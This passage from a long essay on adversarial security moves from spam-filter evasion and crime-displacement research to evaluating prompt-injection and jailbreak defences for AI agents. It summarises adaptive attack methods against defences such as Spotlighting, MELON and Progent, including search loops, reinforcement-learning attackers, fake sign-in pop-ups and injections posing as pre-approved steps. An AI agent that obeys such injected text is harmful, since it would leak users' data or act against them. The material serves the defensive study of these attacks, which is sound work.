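For example, suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 5, and a spammer's message scores 9. Rewording the message would take off 2 points and cost $1, adding innocent-looking text would take off 2 points and cost $3, and switching web hosts would take off 4 points and cost $6. The cheapest way to lose the necessary 4 points is to reword the message and add the text, for $4. If the defender lowers the threshold to 4, the spammer has to lose 5 points, and the cheapest way is to reword the message and switch hosts, for $7. Any spammer who gains between $4 and $7 from a delivered message then stops disguising it. Lowering the threshold again to 3 would not raise the cost of evasion, because rewording and switching hosts already take off 6 points.

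Finding the set of changes that takes the least effort becomes hard when there are many features, but Dalvi and colleagues found a method that gets as close to the answer as the user likes. They then worked out the best filter to use against a spammer who behaves this way. The new filter accounts for the possibility that each innocent-looking message is disguised spam. In their experiments, it could greatly outperform a filter trained in the standard way.

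They had the two sides take turns, beginning with a filter that assumes no one is trying to fool it. They did not look for a general equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. The number of possible strategies is enormous, and an equilibrium assumes that the opponent plays perfectly, which they considered highly unrealistic.

Their model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter's weights. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it. They found efficient methods for linear filters, which add up weights in this way, and showed that these methods worked on real spam data. Secrecy can thus add to the cost of evasion without ruling it out. In the first example, suppose that finding a way past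 the defence cost 1,000. If the attacker then used it 200 times, this would add only 5 to the cost of each attempt, and evasion would still bring a net gain of 5 per attempt. With only 50 attempts, it would add 20 to each, and evasion would bring a net loss of 10 per attempt.

### When the defender commits first

In 2016 Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced a more general version of the problem, called strategic classification. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, describes it as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before replying. The defender announces a rule for sorting people or messages. Everyone affected by the rule then chooses which features to present, by maximising

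value of the resulting decision − cost of changing the features

The defender needs to find the rule that makes the fewest errors after everyone has adjusted to it. In performative prediction, this is called the optimal rule, and it may differ from the stable rule that retraining finds.

Suppose a service gives each new account a trust score and wants to keep out accounts whose true score is below 50. Acceptance is worth 20 to an abuser, and raising the score costs 1 per point. If the service sets the bar at 50, any abuser who starts above 30 will find it worthwhile to reach it. A bar of 70 keeps out every abuser with a true score below 50, because reaching it would cost them more than 20. But honest users with scores between 50 and 70 must now raise their scores too. If acceptance is worth only 10 to them, those who start below 60 will give up. The service loses more honest users this way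 as the gap grows between what acceptance is worth to abusers and what it is worth to honest users.

How well a defender can solve the problem depends on the form of the costs. Hardt and colleagues proved that efficient and nearly optimal rules exist when costs are "separable", meaning that each set of features has its own number and the cost of changing from one set to another is the difference between their numbers. The trust score works this way. They also proved that learning a good rule can be impossible when costs can take any form.

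Podimata also separates gaming from improvement. An applicant who changes schools only to get a better class rank has gamed an admissions rule, whereas one who studies harder has become a better student. Improvement happens in security too. If a bulk mailer starts writing only to people who have asked for its messages in order to get past a spam filter, the filter has served its purpose.

Most of this work assumes that people know the rule completely. Podimata considers this far from true in practice and finds that researchers have not yet agreed on a standard model of partial knowledge. Security teams seldom publish their rules, but committing to a rule can still help them, as long as attackers come to believe the commitment. In the earlier example of the group that leaves when blocking reaches 40%, committing to that level would have prevented the swings that retraining caused.

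### How often crime moves

In these models, attackers move if another target is good enough and easy enough to reach. Criminologists have often tested whether offenders do this, because a common objection to crime prevention is that it only moves crime elsewhere. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. In a subsample of 13 studies with enough data to compare sizes, they found that when crime moved to other places, it tended to increase there by less than it fell in the target area.

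The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives a breakdown by type for 572 of these observations.

| What could change | Times examined | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

Displacement and diffusion are nearly tied only because of the first row. In the other 300 observations, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Changes of method probably matter most to someone running a filter, but evaluators looked for them only 49 times.

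These percentages count every observation equally, whether the effect was large or small. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers coded each observation by whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. That is a much weaker standard than showing that the countermeasure caused the change. Evaluators can also miss displacement when offenders move to a district whose figures the evaluators cannot get, or switch to a crime that is harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

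Later reviews pooled effect sizes. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found 44 evaluations of police work concentrated on small areas, such as crackdowns and hot-spot patrols. Across the 16 with enough data to pool, crime fell significantly in the target areas. The change in the surrounding areas was not statistically significant, but it was in the direction of diffusion. A later review of measures covering medium-sized and large areas pooled 20 studies and again found a significant fall in crime, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall. An average near zero could hide displacement in some places and diffusion in others.

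Crime moves so little partly because moving is difficult for offenders. They tend to work in places they know, where they can judge the risks and find their way out, and they pick targets that suit their skills. Displacement therefore becomes less likely with distance from the original area, a pattern criminologists call "familiarity decay". Some alternative areas are also closed to them, for example because rival drug dealers defend their territory.

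Diffusion needs a different explanation, because the nearby targets are no better protected than before. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute it to offenders' mistakes. Some offenders are unsure how far the extra risk extends and avoid a wider area than they need to. Others overestimate how much the crime's rewards have fallen relative to the effort. Both explanations suggest that diffusion could fade as offenders learn where a measure stops applying.

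Displacement may also take time to appear. In a 2004 evaluation of gates that closed off the alleys behind houses, Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield found that burglars began to enter by the front more often, but only after a delay. Crime in the area still fell substantially. A short follow-up would have shown that fall but not the change in method.

### The weighted displacement quotient

If crime falls in one area and rises in the next, the two changes may be unrelated. Bowers and Johnson (2003) devised the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) to relate them in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*. The WDQ compares the number of crimes in three areas: the area that received the measure (R), a buffer area where displaced crime would probably go (D), and a control area that tracks the general trend (C).

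WDQ = (D after / C after − D before / C before) ÷ (R after / C after − R before / C before)

The denominator of the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) measures the direct effect and is negative if the target area did better than the control area. The numerator makes the same comparison between the buffer and the control area. If both the target and the buffer improved relative to the control area, the WDQ is positive, which points to diffusion, and a value above 1 means that the buffer gained more than the target. A value between 0 and −1 suggests that displacement cancelled part of the benefit. A value of −1 means that displacement cancelled all of the benefit, and a value below −1 means that the countermeasure did more harm than good.

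The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix D* gives figures for a police project in a deprived neighbourhood of mostly rented housing in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The numerator of the WDQ is 157/318 − 178/308 = −0.084 and the denominator is 110/318 − 207/308 = −0.326, so the WDQ is 0.258. The appendix prints 0.411, which does not follow from its counts, but both values indicate diffusion smaller than the direct effect.

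The result can also be expressed in numbers of crimes. If crime in the target and buffer areas had risen by 3%, as it did in the control area, they would have had about 214 and 184 crimes. The target area had 110, which is 104 fewer, and the buffer area had 157, which is 27 fewer. Dividing 27 by 104 gives about 0.26. If the control area is a fair guide to what would otherwise have happened, then for every 100 crimes the project prevented in the target area, there were about 26 fewer in the buffer area.

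The quotient becomes erratic when the direct effect is small, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Ratcliffe and Breen's *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* evaluated seven weeks of highly visible police patrols in Camden, New Jersey, by comparing the weeks before the operation with the weeks after it. The WDQ was 0.686 for four types of crime combined. For vehicle crime alone it was −42.5, which, taken literally, would mean that displacement was more than 40 times as large as the benefit. Vehicle crime had fallen by 32% in the target area, 7% in the buffer and 30% in the rest of the city, so the formula was dividing by a very small direct effect.

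The sign of the WDQ can also mislead. During the operation, the WDQ for vehicle crime was 2.3, which looks like exceptional diffusion. But vehicle crime had fallen by only 5% in the target area and 2% in the buffer, while it fell by 44% elsewhere in Camden. The WDQ was positive because both areas had done worse than the control, which made both its numerator and denominator positive. Applying Bowers and Johnson's own premise prevents this error, since they attribute displacement to a measure only if crime fell in the target area to begin with.

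*A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler and Ratcliffe, 2018) proposes adding and subtracting the changes instead of dividing them. This method needs a second control area, for the buffer. Wheeler and Ratcliffe applied it to the Lancashire figures, with invented numbers for the second control area, and estimated 118 fewer crimes, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 196. The interval is wide even though crime in the target area had almost halved. If each area had only about five crimes to begin with, the intervention would have to prevent more than 12 for its effect to be distinguishable from chance. The effects of countermeasures on rare attacks are hard to detect for the same reason.

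### Visible and hidden countermeasures

An attacker can avoid a protected target only by recognising it in time. Airport metal detectors were very easy to recognise. The economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings in the three years after American airports installed them in 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler looked at other attacks as well, using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnappings. Enders put the substitution at about one for one, according to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*.

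A 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley supports the same conclusion. According to a summary by CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime prevention programmes, five studies of airport security found on average about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period, with no significant effect on the total. Four of the five used data from the same two decades, so they are hardly independent. The total also counts a kidnapping and the hijacking of a full airliner as one event each, so airport security may have reduced harm without reducing the number of attacks.

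Lojack, a radio transmitter that police can use to find a stolen car, is the standard example of a hidden countermeasure. The installer hides it in the car and puts no sticker on the window. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) found that after Lojack arrived, car theft fell sharply in American city centres and more modestly in the rest of each state, while other crimes barely changed. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles. These are raw declines, so other causes may have contributed.

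Only about 2% of cars had the device. To see how so few could matter, consider the thief's decision in Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*. A thief steals a car if

B × (1 − p) − J × p ≥ C

where B is the payment for the car, p is the chance of failure, J is the loss from going to jail and C is the cost of the theft. Suppose that B is 1,000, J is 5,000, and p is 5% for an ordinary car and 90% for one with a tracker. An ordinary car is then worth 950 − 250 = 700 to the thief before the cost of stealing it, and a car with a tracker is worth −4,400.

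If thieves can tell which cars have trackers, they avoid those cars, and the others remain as attractive as before. If thieves know only that 2% of cars have one, the chance of failure rises to 6.7% for every car, and each is worth 598 to a thief. Stealing any car then no longer pays if the theft costs between 598 and 700 to carry out. Buyers of stolen cars run a greater risk, because a single tracker can lead the police to their workshop. A workshop that takes in 50 cars has a 64% chance of receiving at least one with a tracker.

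Mexico is a closer comparison than airports, because the device was the same and only its visibility differed. Ford installed Lojack in certain models in four Mexican states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) estimated that these cars' risk of theft fell by 48%, which meant 119 fewer thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by 22 a year, so displacement offset about 18% of the reduction. The study found no clear shift to other models, probably because many thieves were supplying parts for particular cars.

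The size of that displacement is less certain than its direction. In the 2008 version of the paper, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those averted. Even by the later estimate, advertising which models were protected made the device harm other car owners instead of helping them. Advertising also made the device more valuable to the people who had it. Ayres and Levitt estimated that American buyers of Lojack received less than 10% of its total benefit, because a hidden tracker does not make thieves less likely to choose the buyer's car. People therefore buy too few hidden devices and have a private reason to prefer visible ones, which divert thieves to other people's cars.

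Visible protection does not always cause displacement. After a terrorist attack on the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the police guarded every Jewish institution in the city around the clock. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) used this as a natural experiment, since the choice of streets to guard had nothing to do with car theft. Car thefts fell substantially near the guards but did not change appreciably farther away. Some thieves may have given up, or their thefts may have spread so thinly over the city that no street saw a noticeable rise. Tighter security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s also reduced crime there, with no sign of a shift to other robberies.

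Visibility therefore seems to matter most when attackers have a good substitute, as hijackers did. Like covert policing, a hidden measure deters only attackers who know about it.

### Do findings about streets apply online?

Most of this evidence concerns burglary, car theft and street markets, where moving means travelling to an unfamiliar place. Online, moving may take a few minutes. If one AI model refuses a request, the user can send it to another model. If the police close an attack-for-hire site, its customers can look for a different one.

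In the first example, suppose that the extra cost of moving falls from 10 to 1. Moving is now worthwhile for attackers with a V above about 31, down from 57, and evading beats moving only for a V above 380, up from 200. Fewer attackers therefore stop, and fewer try to evade. The defended service's own figures improve more, but a smaller share of that improvement is real. Some of it is still real because attackers who move succeed 35% of the time instead of 50%. If the other target had been just as good and had cost no more to attack, some of them would probably have been there already.

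Moving is not always easy online, either. The phishers who attacked Facebook paid for botnets to keep their campaign going on the site, presumably because the hijacked accounts and their owners' friends were of no use elsewhere. Like the Mexican thieves who wanted parts for a particular model, they valued something that only certain targets had. An attacker who wants any working credit card or any capable AI model has far more targets to choose from. The online counterpart of distance is probably similarity, meaning how much of an attacker's software, accounts and knowledge still works on the next service. If so, displacement should be greatest between services that run the same software or apply the same checks.

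Hidden countermeasures may work less well online. A car thief who guesses wrong about a tracker can go to jail, whereas a spammer who guesses wrong usually loses one message and learns something about the filter. Lowd and Meek's results suggest how far such learning can go. Defenders can slow this learning by delaying their response or, as Facebook did, concealing it, but they cannot count on a penalty like jail to discourage guessing.

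The 26% and 27% figures from the crime reviews are therefore poor forecasts for online services. Nearly half of the observations concerned moves between places, where familiarity decay helps limit displacement. The reasons behind the figures are more likely to apply online, because they depend on how valuable a substitute is and how hard it is to reach.

Displacement is also harder to measure online. Police analysts can draw a buffer on a map, although Ratcliffe and Breen warn that a badly drawn one distorts the result. If it is too small, some displaced crimes land in the control area and make the measure look more effective than it was. An online service has no obvious neighbours, so an analyst can easily choose a control that has received displaced attacks. Suppose that two similar services each receive 1,000 attacks a month. One improves its filter, and 400 of its attacks move to the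 other. An analyst who uses the second service as a control would expect 1,400 attacks on the first, see only 600, and credit the filter with preventing 800 when it prevented none. Gonzalez-Navarro avoided comparing Mexican states for the same reason, and instead compared each group of cars with its own past. With that method, however, anything else that changed at the same time can be mistaken for an effect of the countermeasure.

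## Testing a defence against attackers who know it

An attacker who is choosing between evading, moving and stopping needs some idea of how the defence works. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows this very well. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on a secret design, so that it would cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key had to stay secret, and users had to be able to change it at will. An army can replace a lost key more easily than a whole system whose secret design the enemy has captured.

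Secrecy gained Facebook time against phishers, and Kerckhoffs's principle allows it, but a tester who follows the principle gives a defence no credit for secrets that attackers may later discover. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning. It lets defenders keep a secret only if the secret is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. Defenders may therefore keep secret the random numbers that a system draws afresh for every input, but not a fixed pattern of noise in its outputs, because an attacker can find the pattern by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

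### Describing the attacker

A threat model describes the attackers that a defence should withstand. Carlini and colleagues include the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and capabilities cover access and budget. Without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially false because no defence withstands an attacker who can rewrite the model.

Suppose the defence protects an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email and a calendar, and the agent reads its user's inbox. An attacker might try to make it forward a private message, and a tester can check the log of sent mail to see whether the attack worked. Jailbreaks are harder to score because someone has to judge whether each answer is harmful.

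The attacker's knowledge can range from "white box", where the attacker knows the model's parameters and every detail of the defence, to "black box", where the attacker can only send inputs and see the results. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) consider a threat model convincing only if the attacker at least knows the model's architecture and training method and can query it.

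Access includes what the attacker can change and what the attacker sees in return. In this example, the attacker can send emails to the user but cannot alter the user's instructions. An attacker who sees a filter's numerical scores can tell whether a failed attempt came close, which is often not clear from the agent's behaviour. In image recognition research, attackers are usually allowed to change each pixel only slightly. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit poorly matches real threats. But it makes robustness measurable, and they think a defence that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

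The budget is the number of attempts and the amount of computation available to the attacker. Researchers disagree most about the budget, because setting it too low can make almost any defence look good.

### How image defences fell

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model make a mistake. The alteration can be so slight that two pictures of a dog look identical to a person, while the model labels one of them a truck. Researchers proposed many ways to classify such images correctly, and when those failed, they tried to detect the images instead.

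*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods. Three of them relied on a second neural network trained to recognise altered images. On pictures of handwritten digits, two of these three caught at least 98% of attacks by someone who did not know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner then generated images that had to fool the classifier and the detector together. They succeeded every time against both detectors, with alterations only about 10% larger than before. They also evaded the other eight methods, although two of the ten made attacks noticeably harder on simple images.

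The next year Athalye and colleagues found a common reason why weak defences had passed their tests. Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. Some defences made the gradient useless, for instance by rounding pixel values so that a change had no effect unless it was large enough to round to a different value. The standard attack failed, but images that could fool the model still existed. Athalye and colleagues got past the rounding by calculating the gradient as if the rounded values changed smoothly rather than in steps.

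"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obscuring the gradients that attacks use. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One defence had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack when combined with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks on itself. The new attack reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training alone achieved about 50%. Adding the defence had made the model weaker because the model was trained against an attack that the defence had badly weakened.

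Researchers then began routinely attacking their own defences, but the results did not improve much. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more defences, although the developers of nearly all of them had run adaptive tests. Many developers had reused someone else's attack on an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but they had to study each defence separately, and no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Language models that write and revise attacks have since weakened that conclusion, though people still have to decide what to optimise.

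Researchers can come to treat advice on spotting bad tests as a standard to meet. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of a disrupted gradient, such as random guessing that finds adversarial examples when the gradient attack finds none, but warned that the signs might not cover every case. According to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient evidence that a defence was sound.

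*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up in experiments, but that it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other threat models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers forgot these lessons when they turned to language models. Developers were testing defences with stored collections of old jailbreaks, or with general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, most of which had published attack success rates near zero, and reached rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

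All their attacks follow the same loop of four steps. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the way of producing the next candidates. The paper describes four families of attack that use this loop:

- Gradient attacks calculate which replacement words would bring the model closer to the response the attacker wants. They are unreliable, because text changes a whole word at a time and small changes can have unpredictable effects.
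- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks and is itself retrained to favour the kinds that score well. It had five tries in each session and 32 sessions for each target.
- Search attacks keep a pool of past attempts. One language model writes variations on them, and another grades the results from 1 to 10. Each search could make up to 800 queries.
- Human attackers revise their attempts by trial and error. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

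For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best. They also kept each developer's own test tasks where possible, so the results below do not rank the defences.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 96% with gradients, 98% with reinforcement learning |
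| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for both |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Using a check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks for agents, the stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Many successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a necessary part of the user's own, so reminding the model of the user's request did not help.

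The jump from 1% to 95% depends heavily on the model behind the defence, as three of the models in the study show.

| Model | Defence | Stock attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% |
| | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% |
| | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% |
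| | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 4% | 99% |

Running the same attack with and without a defence shows what the defence contributes. Spotlighting hardly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it lowered the search attack's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Testing with the stock attack could not have shown this reduction, because that attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

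Keeping the workings of the MELON defence secret made attacks less successful, but most still succeeded. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. In tests on one model, an attacker who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for an attacker who knew exactly how it worked.

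Human attackers, as a group, did better than the automated search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, whereas the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans because it sets many contestants against a single run of a program. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

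A defence can fail every such challenge and still stop nearly all attempts. In one contest task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of attempts succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would be 87%.

### Other tests of agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already found the same weakness on a smaller scale in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They attacked eight defences on two small open-weight models and succeeded more than half the time against each one. One defence flagged text to which a language model assigned low probability, since optimised attacks often look like gibberish. On one model, an attack optimised without regard to this filter succeeded in 24 of 100 test cases, while one optimised to read more naturally succeeded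 in 76.

Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the models and prompts, which outsiders would not have for a commercial model. They tested the defences one at a time and did not measure how much the defences interfered with normal use. Combining defences might make them stronger, but Nasr and colleagues combined several filters and still bypassed them.

The benchmark by Jain and colleagues, in which commercial models attacked one another, gives the attacker far fewer advantages. The attacker sees only the defending model's replies, and the defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. The abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gives success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% over fifteen rounds, slightly higher than the figures quoted earlier, and at most 1% on the first turn. These rates are far below those of Nasr and colleagues, but the models, tasks and budgets all differ, so the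 gap does not show that newer models are safer.

Three attacking models together also found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. Average success rates hid weaknesses in individual scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. The 95% confidence intervals for that scenario, 36% to 80% and 1% to 30%, are wide but do not overlap.

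Adapting the attack often made little difference in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers placed pop-ups on copies of ten websites. The pop-ups looked like ordinary sign-in, verification or permission notices, but their buttons led to harmful downloads or attacker-controlled pages. An attacking model could revise each pop-up in up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. The attacks then succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against agents that saw only the screen and against agents that could also read the page's code.

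Most of the defences had already failed against the original pop-ups, which succeeded about 90% of the time without a defence. Adaptation mattered for the few that had worked, such as SnapGuard, which examines screenshots. The success rate of attacks on it rose from 15.9% to 80.6% for one type of agent and from 24.3% to 78.3% for the other. Several of the defences had stopped nearly all the attacks in an older benchmark, where the pop-ups openly stated what the attacker wanted. A better test would have revealed their weaknesses even with fixed attacks.

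### Why fixed test sets wear out

A fixed test set measures resistance to the attacks it contains. The result is useful if those attacks are a fair sample of what attackers will do, but repeated use gradually makes the sample less fair. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a filter that each catch 90% of all attacks, and tests them on the same 100 attacks. The best version will probably catch about 95 by luck. If the team then trains that version on the five it missed, it may catch all 100, even though its catch rate for other attacks has barely changed.

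An attacker will look for attacks that the filter misses. If each new attempt has a 10% chance of getting past the filter, fifteen independent attempts have a 79% chance of at least one success. The test set does not measure this risk, because its attacks do not change when they fail.

Goodhart's law applies here because developers use known attacks both to build a defence and to measure it, so they can learn little from the results about unknown attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They also warn developers against optimising for the new automated attacks. A saved collection of last year's adaptive attacks is also a fixed test set and has the same problem, as developers found when they reused old attacks to test image defences.

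Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector on their own pop-ups, and the attacks' success rate fell from 87% or more to zero. But they measured this drop using the original pop-ups, and they report no new adaptive attack on the retrained detector. The retrained detector also raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of similar but harmless pop-ups, depending on the type of agent, up from about 1%. It had apparently learned to recognise how the test pages looked more than what made them dangerous.

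Fixed tests are still useful because they take little effort to run and let developers check that an update has not reopened an old weakness. A bad result is also informative, since a defence that fails against known attacks is unlikely to stop new ones.

### How strong should the attacker be?

A common objection to adaptive tests is that real attackers are weaker. Most do not have the model's parameters, a computing cluster or a research team, and a service can suspend an account after a few dozen suspicious attempts. Many people who attempt misuse give up quickly. Even Nasr and colleagues, who give the attacker ample computing power, accept that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

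Their attacks did not require especially large resources, however. Successful search attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro typically needed only 14 queries to get past Spotlighting and 46 to get past PIGuard. The highest such figure in the study was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. Zhang and colleagues used a small open-weight model as the attacker and allowed it ten rounds. Query limits would slow such attackers down, but an attacker would not need a government's resources to make this many queries.

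In the tests of filters, the attacker received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. This was more generous than the number of queries allowed, since many services would not reveal the score. The contestants did not receive it and still produced hundreds of successful attacks on filters.

Attackers can also benefit from other people's work. When Zhang and colleagues took pop-ups that had worked on one model and tried them unchanged on two others, the pop-ups succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average. Someone with a large budget can therefore find an attack on one system and pass it to people who have no budget.

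Athalye and colleagues also object to limits on computing because they do not consider a defence more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. This is convincing when the difference is a few seconds, but a large enough difference in effort does protect a system, as in cryptography. Nasr and colleagues count effort as protection only if an attack needs well over a day's computing on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. A service that can ban attackers may reasonably set a lower threshold, and the hours and dollars an attack takes are then worth measuring separately.

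Evaluations should probably report attack success at several numbers of attempts. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes the results: adaptive prompt injections in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and over 99%. The much lower observed rate at a hundred attempts suggests that some targets are much harder than others, which neither the one-attempt figure nor the hundred-attempt figure would show alone.

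### Limiting what an agent can do

The defences so far try to make a model recognise bad text or ignore it. Another approach is to assume that the model may be fooled and limit what it can do afterwards. Narisetty and colleagues compare this to how programmers dealt with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers solved the problem by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, so that the database could never read the text as a command. Trying to recognise malicious input had not solved it.

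A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, so the check has to be outside the model. One system, CaMeL, plans the agent's actions from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. An email can then supply a name or a date but cannot add a step to the plan. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. Nasr and colleagues left such systems out of their tests because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the test scenarios. The researchers also say these systems suit only some tasks.

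Progent, another system of this kind, checks every action against rules about which tools the agent may use and how. An ordinary program does the checking, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them while the agent works. Narisetty and colleagues aimed their adaptive attack at this language model. They wrote a prompt injection by hand that disguised the harmful action as a routine step with prior approval, hoping the model would add a rule allowing it.

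| Simulated application | No defence | Progent, stock attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the stock one overall, although slightly more often in banking. The workspace tasks don't test Progent, because the agent ignored the attacks even without a defence. Excluding them raises the average attack success rates to 38.7% with no defence, 6.4% for the stock attack against Progent and 4.0% for the adaptive one, so Progent still produces a large reduction.

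The test was small, covering one weak open-weight agent, eight user tasks in each application and a single template for the adaptive attack. Three repetitions gave similar results, but all of them used the same weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise, which was meant to fool the rule-writing model, also made the agent less likely to obey. They did not optimise the attack automatically or test attacks that do harm using only permitted actions. They also work for a company that builds this kind of defence, though they are frank about these limits. Progent's developers had earlier reported similar rates, about 0.5% to 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks.

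Under attack, the agent completed 45.2% of its tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it, and with Progent it needed about fifteen times as many calls to a language model per task. Some of the fall in successful attacks may have happened because the agent did less.

Even a perfect check on actions does not stop a poisoned document from causing a misleading summary, since writing a summary is permitted. The check is also awkward for tasks in which untrusted text has to lead to an action, such as adding a meeting to the calendar because an email proposes one. Asking the user to approve each action helps, but people who have to approve many actions stop reading them carefully.

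### When the attack fails

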